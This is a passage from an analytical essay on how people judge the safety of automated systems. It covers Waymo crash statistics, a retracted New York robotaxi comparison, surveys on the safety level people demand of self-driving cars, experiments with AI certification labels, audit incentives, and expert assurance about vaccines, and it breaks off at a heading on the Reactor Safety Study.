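Another team might have used a different rule for which crashes to count, but the overall result does not depend on the exact rule. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes had counted, its rate would still have been 37 per cent below the human rate. The two rates would have been equal only if more than 200 Waymo crashes had counted, instead of 64.

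| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Waymo: human benchmark | Waymo: reduction in injury crashes | IIHS: reduction in police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not studied |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 68% |

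The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall (82 and 81 per cent), but their results for San Francisco and Austin look very different. IIHS had little data for Austin because Waymo began only a limited service there in 2024. The difference in San Francisco is harder to explain, though IIHS counted crashes whether or not anyone was hurt, and its data end eighteen months earlier than Waymo's. Waymo's weighting towards the districts where it drives most may also have raised its San Francisco benchmark.

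Waymo's injury rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 to 0.86, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. Most of the variation in Waymo's percentages therefore comes from the benchmark, so any check of the 90 per cent figure for San Francisco should start with the 6.71.

The IIHS study is an independent analysis of company data. The crash reports came from the companies, and the mileage came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners", Waymo's safety page also quotes the institute's chief research officer praising the company's openness. A mistake in the original reports would affect both analyses, but none of this is a reason to reject the result.

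The study's findings also apply to only one company, rather than to robotaxis in general. Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes and Zoox had 10, but neither company published its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Unreported crashes and mismatched units

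According to the federal estimate that Waymo uses, human drivers do not tell the police about 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property. Robotaxi companies have to report far more of their crashes, so a comparison of raw counts would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

Waymo corrects for this by raising its human benchmark for injury crashes. The correction accounts for only a small part of the reduction in crashes. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and the reduction from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that the true correction may differ between cities. It makes no correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

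The correction matters more for Waymo's publicity. In a blog post, Waymo (2026) calls the data "unequivocal" and says that at least 841 people avoided injuries. Waymo got this number by subtracting its own count of injury crashes from an estimate for human drivers. Without the correction, the result would be about 510. Either number would be a large benefit, but neither is unequivocal, and Waymo concedes on its methodology page that no perfect comparison exists.

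Another mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company's rate counts its vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make robotaxis look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

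### Which human driver?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. Fitzgerald (2026), writing for Streetsblog, argues that this makes it too low a standard for automated cars, and that investing in public transport would save more lives. The objection has some force, because a passenger whose alternative is a sober driver gains less than the average suggests. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol plays a part in 41 per cent of fatal crashes in the United States.

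Waymo says that comparing its cars with the average human driver shows how they change safety on today's roads. It has also compared its software's ability to avoid collisions with that of an unimpaired, attentive driver. But nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

Both positions are reasonable, because the right benchmark depends on which trips robotaxis replace. If they replace a typical mix of car trips, the benchmark should be the average driver. If they mostly replace taxi rides, it should be taxi drivers, and if they replace bus rides, it should be buses. Waymo says that no public source gives the crashes and mileage of taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

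### The retracted New York report

In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans compared Waymo's crash rates with those of professional drivers in New York City, but they soon retracted the comparison. Open Plans' original announcement, *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, put Waymo's national rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at one and a half times that of the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes was about two-thirds lower than theirs.

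The alarming figure was based on three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles, compared with 16 crashes in 1.75 billion miles for the city's for-hire vehicles. With one fewer Waymo crash, the rates would have been about the same. The researchers' 95 per cent intervals overlapped, at 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet, and they acknowledged that the true rates might be comparable.

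Even if all the data had been right, the figure would have been almost no evidence. If Waymo's true rate were 1.5 times that of the for-hire fleet, three crashes would be only about 1.2 times as likely as if the two rates were equal.

*Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of the three crashes. An empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit the line of stopped cars. The Tesla killed someone in another car, and that car bumped the Waymo. Taxis also get hit while standing still, so leaving out blameless crashes only for Waymo would bias the comparison in its favor, even though it seems absurd to count this one against the Waymo. Vital City, a New York policy journal, recommends recording fault for every crash, which would allow the same rule for both.

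The more serious problem was that the two counts defined "serious injury" differently. According to City Journal, the count for all New York vehicles included fractures and concussions, while the count for taxis and ride-hailing cars covered only injuries that threatened life or were likely to cause lasting disability. Across all vehicles, there were about 13 crashes with a death or serious injury for every fatal crash. The for-hire fleet had 16 crashes with a death or serious injury, and 15 of them were fatal, which would mean that its crashes almost never caused a serious injury without also causing a death.

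If the for-hire fleet had the same ratio as everyone else, it would have had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate would be roughly one-eighth of the fleet's. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the ratio is the same. But changing one definition moved Waymo's result from one and a half times worse than the fleet's to eight times better, which is a good reason not to rely on either figure.

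In *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, Nessen (2026) reported the original findings for the local news site Gothamist. The researchers later withdrew their safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's crash data and definitions, according to an editor's note. Vital City notes that the figure had circulated widely by then.

The current summary, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, calls Waymo's record encouraging but too short for definite conclusions. It still says that for-hire drivers are safer than everyday drivers. City Journal points out that in the report's figures for all injury crashes, Uber and Lyft drivers did slightly worse than other drivers. It is not yet known whether Waymo is safer than New York's professional drivers, and better city data could help answer that.

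### How safe people say a machine must be

Survey answers suggest that a good safety record should persuade many people. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Suraci reports in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* that 3.7 per cent were willing to use an automated vehicle slightly less safe than a "competent and careful" human driver. The share was 36.8 per cent for an equally safe vehicle, 56.5 per cent for a slightly safer one and about 75 per cent for a much safer one.

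The phrase "competent and careful" comes from the standard that the UK government set for automated vehicles in 2024. Nearly two-thirds of respondents would therefore be unwilling to ride in a vehicle that only just met it. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of automated vehicles almost doubled when people considered a 10 per cent cut in deaths and serious injuries instead of no change.

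People may need a better idea of how dangerous roads are before a reduction in casualties can impress them. Respondents guessed, on average, that 11,402 people had been killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The official figure was 29,711, and 92 per cent guessed too low, though some may have been thinking mainly of deaths. Only 37 per cent put road safety among their top two priorities for transport, behind affordability and equality across the country.

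Suraci suggests closing this gap in knowledge to increase support for automated vehicles. That might work, but the surveys did not test it. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) points out that studies usually ask how risky automated vehicles seem and rarely how risky human drivers seem. It cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists, who are especially exposed to drivers' mistakes, viewed automated vehicles more favourably than drivers did.

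Some experiments measure the extra safety that people demand of machines without asking them to compare machines with humans. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) introduced the method in a survey of 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) added 549 people in South Korea. The researchers randomly assigned each person to think about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles, then asked whether they could accept various levels of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people.

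For each kind of vehicle, the researchers fitted a curve relating the level of risk to the share of people who accepted it, then compared the risks that the same share would accept. For deaths, self-driving vehicles had to be 4.7 times as safe in China and 5.5 times as safe in South Korea. The ratios were 2.4 and 4.0 for injuries, and 3.5 in both countries for property damage.

These numbers are more useful for comparing the risk people accept from human drivers and from machines than for setting a licensing standard. Half of the South Korean participants would accept one death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, but the actual rate was more than eight times as high. In China, the actual rate was about ninety times what half the participants would accept. People evidently keep using roads that are more dangerous than they say is acceptable, so they may do the same with robotaxis.

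### Why people demand more of machines

Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment to find the reason. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi. One group read that the taxi driver was as safe as the average human driver, and the other read the same about a self-driving car. The students rated their fear, their trust in the driving and how acceptable the risk was. The self-driving car group found the same risk less acceptable, and lower trust, but not fear, accounted for the difference. In a follow-up study, lower trust and stronger negative feelings helped explain why people were less willing to ride in the self-driving car.

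The study measured trust but did not manipulate it, so the students may have trusted the car less because they already disliked the idea of it. They may also have doubted that the car was as safe as they were told, in which case they were not holding it to a higher standard. People could doubt published crash statistics in the same way, however good the numbers are.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found a different reason in people's opinion of themselves. They asked 1,745 Americans how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would ride in it. Some answered about a self-driving car and others about a human driver. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver.

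Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everybody drove as they did, and the median answer was 66 per cent. The safer people thought their own driving was, the safer they required a self-driving car to be. Their view of their own driving predicted this requirement better than age or gender did. People also showed some aversion to the machine itself. When both were 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average driver, they were more willing to ride with a human than with a self-driving car. At lower safety levels, the difference was not statistically significant.

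A median of 66 per cent is surely too high, but wanting a car to beat the average by a good margin is not necessarily a bias. If a minority of drunk or reckless drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people are safer than the average. A careful driver who switched to a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer than the average driver might well be taking on more risk.

Shariff and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether correcting people's inflated view of their own driving would lower the level of safety they demand from self-driving cars, and concluded that these biases are hard to overcome. They worry that such high demands will lead to more deaths. They cite a RAND Corporation study, which estimated that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10 per cent safer than average, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives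 over thirty years. Liu and colleagues warn that such cars would still crash often, and that people might react so strongly that they stopped using them.

### A good record and an unconvinced public

Waymo's injury record is already better than the participants in these experiments demanded. Waymo estimates that its cars have injury crashes about one-sixth as often as average human drivers, and IIHS's figure works out at about one-fifth. Nobody can yet say whether its record on deaths is as good, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet has less than a fifth of the human death rate would take almost 1.4 billion miles without a death.

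Most Americans remain uneasy about driverless cars. In the Pew and Heartbeat surveys of early 2026, the great majority of people who had never ridden in one did not expect to feel very comfortable doing so. Waymo's researchers had already published favourable comparisons with human drivers covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, but the IIHS study had not yet appeared.

Many respondents had probably never seen the figures. Others may have seen them but distrusted them because they came from the company. In research for the UK government, participants were hesitant about letting developers assess their own performance. Some respondents may also have believed the figures and still felt nervous, because comfort depends on more than the chance of a crash. The polls cannot separate these explanations. Publicity could help reach people who haven't seen the figures, and independent analysis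 could help persuade those who distrust them, but neither would do much for people who believe the figures and are still nervous.

The surveys and experiments described here also leave open how people respond to a real fleet's crash data, because participants were asked only about imaginary vehicles. In a direct test, one group would see the IIHS results, a second would see the same results attributed to Waymo, and a third would see nothing relevant. Everyone would then estimate how often the cars crash and say whether they would ride in one. If the first two groups' estimates differed, the source would matter. If both groups gave lower estimates than the third but were no more willing to ride, the obstacle would be something other than disbelief.

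## Certification and independent audit

Someone who distrusts a company's own safety figures can ask for an outsider's judgement instead. A certificate of that judgement records only that the system passed, since that is all everyone else needs to know. How much this should reassure anybody depends on who examined the system, and "certified" can refer to several quite different arrangements.

Under self-certification, the developer examines its own product. American carmakers, for example, declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve each model before it goes on sale. In a paid audit, the developer hires an outside firm to examine the product. Under government approval, a public body decides whether the developer may sell or operate the product, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires for self-driving cars. These categories overlap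 in practice because a regulator may leave much of the examination to the company, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) summarises a dispute among researchers over who should audit AI systems. Outside auditors may not be allowed to see material that the company treats as a trade secret. The company's own auditors can see it, but their findings usually stay inside the company, so outsiders can't tell whether managers acted on them. Even an honest developer may be too easily satisfied. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, had no problem trusting a model he had chosen himself, but said he had the least trust when he was only the user.

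Some certificates cover the user instead of the machine. An American survey experiment tested a proposal to make drivers regularly show that they understand what self-driving technology can and cannot do. The proposal raised people's trust in the government and in other drivers, and made both Republicans and Democrats more willing to share the road with self-driving vehicles. The result is useful for driver assistance, where trusting the system too much can be fatal, but it is not evidence about certifying the cars.

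### What 84 workshop participants preferred

In March 2026 the UK government published a study of how people would want a self-driving car to prove that it drives as well as a "careful and competent" human. The researchers held six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk. Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert and worked through road scenarios. Then each group sorted different kinds of safety evidence by how much they valued them. In a survey afterwards, 84 participants each picked the one kind of information they would trust most:

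| Kind of information | Number who chose it |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world outcomes, such as collisions and injuries | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent human driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare scenarios | 8 |
| Clear explanations of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Personal or public experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

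(The report prints 41.2 per cent for certification, but 35 out of 84 is 41.7 per cent, so the counts are a better guide than the percentages.)

Survey respondents chose certification more than twice as often as any other option, and the workshop discussions were consistent with this. Nobody suggested that companies should "mark their own homework". Non-drivers in Leicester said they would trust the government or its driving agencies but not the companies, which have a commercial reason to get cars onto the road quickly. One participant in Norfolk was suspicious even of magazine reviews, saying "I would question what they're being paid."

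This was a small qualitative study and, by its own account, does not represent the country. The 84 answers were also not fully independent, because participants had spent a session talking in six groups and some groups had settled on a shared view. The most popular category combined private audits with approval by a regulator, so the survey doesn't show which of the two people wanted. The survey also separated kinds of evidence that overlap in practice. For example, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison of Waymo with human drivers was an outside body's analysis of real-world crashes, so someone who likes that sort of evidence could reasonably have chosen either category.

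The main limitation is that these are stated preferences. Only six people chose experience from trials, yet in the Guangzhou study trust rose after a single uneventful ride. Several participants seemed aware that their answers might change. Non-drivers in Leicester said they wanted all the evidence because the technology was new, and compared it with flying, where people trust what has gone before. One participant in Stirling would not look up any safety data and would assume from the government's approval that somebody had done the testing. A certificate is useful to her because it saves her from checking the data, but without checking she would be unlikely to notice a bad certificate.

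### Experiments with AI labels

Experiments can test whether certificates have the effects people say they would have. Scharowski and colleagues used a Swiss foundation's Digital Trust Label, an existing certificate. It has 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A company applies voluntarily, and auditors check its product against the criteria. Once the company has fixed any faults, it can hold the label for three years, with two audits in that time.

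The researchers surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or lending) and one low-stakes use (recommending music, planning routes or comparing prices), and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again as if each had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. On average, people still trusted labelled high-stakes systems less than unlabelled low-stakes ones.

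The survey had no comparison group, and its questions may have encouraged the result. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked whether a label would make people more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71 per cent said yes. Those people might then have felt inconsistent giving the same trust rating as before.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to see a label or not. In their first two experiments, participants imagined applying for a job at a company where a fictional AI called MyJob decided who got an interview. The researchers measured cognitive trust (believing that the system is competent), affective trust (believing that it means well) and intention to use such systems, all on 7-point scales. The second experiment added a more detailed label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and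 the third used that label with a sample of the UK population. These were the differences between people who saw a label and people who didn't:

| Experiment | Participants | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simple label | 128 | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2, simple label | 232 in all | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2, detailed label | 232 in all | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
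| 3, detailed label | 846 | +0.77 | +0.99 | +0.55 |

A label raised trust in every experiment, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The simple label raised cognitive trust about twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same fictional system and recruited people in the same way. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. The third experiment had by far the largest sample, and the most representative, so its smaller figures are probably the best estimate. However, all its participants were told that some AI systems had earned a label for trustworthiness, and the unlabelled systems were described as not having received one. People outside a laboratory are rarely told this, and may not realise that a certificate is missing.

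That may also partly explain why people trusted an unlabelled system less after seeing a labelled one. If this happens in real markets, a voluntary label could harm a safe product whose maker had not applied for it.

The rise in affective trust is odd because one of the statements used to measure it was "MyJob cares about my well-being", which no audit could establish about software. Wording alone may be enough to give this impression. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made no significant difference to how people judged particular driving scenarios, but those who read it saw the technology as more benevolent and easier to use. Certifiers who want calibrated trust would do better to name the property they tested.

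### When labels make no difference

Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This fits the earlier finding that people who can't check a system judge whoever vouches for it. It also means a seal can do little to raise trust among people who already distrust the government or the auditors.

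Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine handing inherited money to an automated financial adviser or a human one. Some were told nothing more about the automated adviser. Some read that a reliable agency had certified its processes as unbiased. Others read that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input, in this case that the adviser would take the customer's investment preferences into account. Neither assurance had much effect on trust. People may have entrusted more money to the verified adviser, but no statistical test confirmed the difference.

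Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. The proof should probably have affected their trust more than the outcome did, because the result of one investment is mostly luck, while a valid proof settles the question it addresses. Their reaction is understandable, though, because the proof concerned whether the adviser would respect their preferences, and they presumably also cared whether it would make them money.

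Tausch and colleagues cite survey data in which about 71 per cent of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. Participants in their own study barely responded to certification. These were different people, so the results don't contradict each other, but the gap is a reason for caution about the 35 choices in the British survey.

One explanation in this literature for the mixed results is that labels help only when trust starts below some threshold. The Swiss ratings fit this explanation, since they rose most for the high-stakes systems, which people had trusted least. The third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues fits less well, because the label was about equally effective for high-stakes and low-stakes systems. Differences in how fully the researchers explained the label, or in who issued it, seem at least as likely to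 matter.

Experience with a system can also matter more than its certification. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of a 2026 experiment, describes 644 people who used an AI to look for bacterial infestation. Before using it, they trusted a certified system slightly more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were a little less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of expectations than an uncertified one, which lowered trust. But certification helped people using unreliable systems to follow correct advice.

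A drop in vigilance after certification matters for any system that needs supervision. A driver who relaxes because an agency has certified the car's steering may be less ready to take the wheel, which would make the car more dangerous than its tests suggested.

### Full approval of the Pfizer vaccine

The Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine offers a test outside the laboratory because its legal status changed while the product stayed the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it for emergency use in December 2020. *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US* explains that this procedure lets the agency permit an unapproved product in an emergency when no adequate, approved alternative exists. Full approval followed on 23 August 2021. According to *Building Vaccine Readiness for Future Pandemics*, full approvals rested on at least six months of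 safety and efficacy data.

In the June 2021 *COVID-19 Vaccine Monitor*, a survey by the health research organisation KFF, about three in ten unvaccinated adults said they would be more likely to get vaccinated if one of the vaccines received full approval. But about two-thirds of all adults either believed the vaccines already had full approval or weren't sure. KFF suggested that the unvaccinated adults' answer might reflect a more general worry about safety. If so, full approval would not necessarily remove that worry.

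Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, looked for an association between the approval and later vaccinations with any COVID-19 vaccine. They point out that some people had stayed unvaccinated because they distrusted the government. Another decision by a government agency seems unlikely to persuade those people.

An association in either direction would be hard to interpret. The Delta variant was filling hospitals that August, which gave people another reason to get vaccinated. Approval also made it easier to require vaccination. The Pentagon ordered it for American troops the day after the FDA's decision, and soldiers could comply without trusting the vaccine any more than before.

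Comparing uptake of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines would help show whether approval itself reassured people, which a count of all COVID-19 vaccines combined can't do. Pfizer's was approved first, and Moderna's stayed under emergency authorisation until January 2022, while Delta affected demand for both. If approval reassured people, Pfizer's share of adults' first doses should have risen in the autumn of 2021, especially where both vaccines were available and employers accepted either.

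The approval should also have changed a careful reader's view of the vaccine less than it might seem, because millions of people had already had it and the trial results were public. Someone who had followed that evidence learned mainly that the FDA had reviewed it thoroughly and agreed. The decision was more informative for people who hadn't followed the evidence, if they trusted the agency.

### When unsafe firms want the certificate most

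A certificate can be evidence against the product that carries it. This happens when certification is voluntary, the checks are weak, and the worst firms have the most to gain. To see how, suppose every certified firm first has to apply and then has to pass. The likelihood ratio of its certificate is then:

(chance that a safe firm applies × chance that it passes) / (chance that an unsafe firm applies × chance that it passes)

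The lenient inspector described earlier passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. If safe and unsafe firms are equally likely to apply, the ratio is 1.9. If unsafe firms are three times as likely to apply, it falls to about 0.63, and anyone who sees the certificate should become more suspicious. For the strict inspector, who passes only 5 per cent of unsafe systems, the same change lowers the ratio from 19 to about 6.3, so the certificate is still respectable evidence of safety.

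In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a TRUSTe privacy seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without one. TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals, charged websites to display its seal. Edelman compared its list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. By these ratings, about 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others.

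Most certified sites were still safe, so the seal itself was no cause for alarm. The comparison is also imperfect, because TRUSTe assessed privacy practices and SiteAdvisor mostly tested for other things. A site could keep its promises about personal data and still send spam. But given the company's name, few visitors would have assumed the seal covered only privacy, and a dishonest site had good reason to buy one to look respectable.

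In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised. By contrast, Edelman found that sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Consumers who notice that seals can mislead may start to distrust honest firms for displaying them. *Why So Skeptical* reports an online experiment with 757 people in which scepticism about a web seal led participants to suspect manipulation, mistrust the provider and feel less protected. A weak certifier can therefore reduce the value of other certifiers' certificates as well as its own.

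Compulsory certification removes the problem of companies choosing whether to apply. If every robotaxi needs approval before it can carry passengers, people can't infer anything about a company's cars from the fact that it applied. The examiner may still approve unsafe cars.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even compulsory audits can be almost useless. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report the results to the state regulator. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

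*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories that had been hiring their own auditors. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The other half kept hiring their own auditors.

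Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where a factory would pass without its reading looking suspiciously low.

These figures show that a pass was weak evidence of compliance. Of every 100 factories, 59 were over the limit, and the auditors reported at most 7 of those. A factory over the limit therefore had at least an 88 per cent chance of passing (52 out of 59). Even if all factories within the limit passed, they were at most about 1.13 times as likely to pass as those over it.

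The new arrangement made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. If false passes for particulates fell by the same proportion, the ratio would have risen to between 5 and 6. The factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. Audits need to be backed by someone who can act on them, such as a regulator or a citizen board with the power to close a plant.

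The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonus each contributed. It does show that auditors' reports depended heavily on these rules, so the members of the public in the British workshops and Swiss interviews were right to care about money. The Swiss interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audited. The trial did not measure public trust, though, and a factory's neighbours could not have told a good report from a bad one without knowing how the auditors were paid.

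Repeat inspection also depends on being able to measure the same thing twice. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney, and a regulator can compare a robotaxi company's crash reports with police records. Some of what AI labels promise is harder to check. When Scharowski and colleagues asked twelve people about the Digital Trust Label, eleven thought the definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two thought so of "fair user interaction". Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a system provided fair user interaction, and a repeat inspection would not necessarily show which was wrong.

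## Assurance from experts and officials

When inspection cannot settle a question, people often rely on expert opinion. Expert assurance may be a doctor's advice, an engineer's testimony or a minister's press release. Those who give it usually expect listeners to accept a conclusion without going through the evidence behind it.

There are three reasons to accept an expert's assurance that a system is safe. The expert may be competent enough to notice if it were unsafe, and she may be honest enough to say so. She may also share the listener's values, so that both mean the same thing by "safe enough".

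Competence is worth little without honesty, and honesty is worth little without competence. Suppose an expert always approves a safe system. If a system is unsafe, she notices with probability *c*, and having noticed, she speaks up with probability *h*. She therefore approves unsafe systems 1 − *ch* of the time, and the likelihood ratio of her approval is:

1 / (1 − *ch*)

If *c* and *h* are both 90 per cent, the ratio is about 5.3. If the expert is equally competent but speaks up only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 1.1, and her approval is almost no evidence of safety. Even if she never misses a danger, the ratio is at most 2 when she keeps quiet about half of them. People who doubt an official's honesty therefore have little reason to be reassured by her qualifications.

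### What Czech doctors thought of the vaccines

The best evidence that expert assurance can change behaviour comes from the Czech Republic. *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a February 2021 survey of doctors, conducted through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country has to join. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89 per cent trusted the approved vaccines, and 90 per cent had already had one or wanted one. Only 24 per cent of the doctors contacted answered, and those who favoured the vaccines may have been more likely to do so. But 88 per cent of Czech doctors later got vaccinated, although no rule required it.

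The public had a very different impression. In a broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults, the average guess was that 61 per cent of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50 per cent. About three-quarters of people put the figure between 20 and 80 per cent, so the average did not come from a split between people who thought all doctors were in favour and people who thought all were against. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists create this impression by pairing each supportive expert with a sceptical one, but they did not test this.

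In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of the sample three charts of the doctors' answers. The other half, the comparison group, saw nothing about the survey. By July, when any adult could get a vaccine, people who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose, and the gap remained at the end of November. Between 25 and 30 per cent of the comparison group stayed unvaccinated, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly one in seven.

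The estimate is 3.5 points with the adjustments the researchers chose in advance, and 4.4 points if they also adjust for chance differences in people's earlier beliefs and vaccinations. Both are statistically significant. Participants reported their own vaccinations, so those who had seen the charts might have felt some pressure to lie. To check, the researchers had a different survey company ask the same people again. Only two people who had reported being vaccinated now said they weren't, one from each group.

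The reason the charts worked is less clear. Two weeks later, they had raised the average estimate of doctors' trust by only 5 points, although the original estimate was 28 points too low. Perhaps a minority changed their minds a lot and everyone else forgot the number or didn't believe it. The comparison group also received no other message about vaccines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the percentages from that of any strong endorsement by doctors.

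Most of the 9,650 doctors were relying on the same trials and regulators, so they do not count as 9,650 separate tests of the vaccine. Their own plans to get vaccinated are good evidence of honesty, though, because a doctor who privately thought the vaccine was dangerous would have had little reason to take it.

### Official wording and the "backfire effect"

Messages about vaccines themselves have a weaker record. In 2011, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to one of five texts or sets of pictures. Four promoted the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR):

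- an explanation that there is no good evidence that the vaccine causes autism
- a description of the three diseases
- a mother's account of her baby's hospital stay with measles
- photographs of sick children

The fifth message was about feeding birds, for comparison. None of the four vaccine messages made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child.

Two of them seemed to increase parents' worries. Parents who read the mother's story thought serious side effects from the vaccine more likely, and those who saw the photographs were more likely to believe that some vaccines cause autism. The explanation about autism reduced that belief, but among the third of parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, it also lowered the estimated share who were "very likely" to vaccinate a future child from 70 to 45 per cent. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that these parents defended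 their attitude by thinking of other objections.

The other parents were already so likely to vaccinate that no message could have raised their intentions much. The three texts came almost verbatim from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, but the researchers didn't tell parents this. The experiment therefore can't show whether hearing from the CDC would have helped or hurt.

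The wider idea that corrections "backfire" owes a lot to a 2010 article by Nyhan and Reifler. In two of its five experiments, correcting a political claim strengthened belief in it among people already inclined to accept it. Nyhan (*Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, 2021) concludes from later research that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice". Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (*Correcting vaccine misinformation*, 2023) also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that vaccine corrections backfire.

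According to Nyhan, corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate, but the improvement often fades. For example, more Americans believed that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 the number had fallen back to its earlier level.

This later research doesn't directly overturn the vaccine result, because the parents' beliefs about autism became more accurate and only their intention to vaccinate fell. But that drop appeared in one subgroup, in answers about a hypothetical child, so I wouldn't put much weight on it without a replication. It is safer to conclude that people can give up a false belief about a product and still not want it.

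### The Reactor Safety Study

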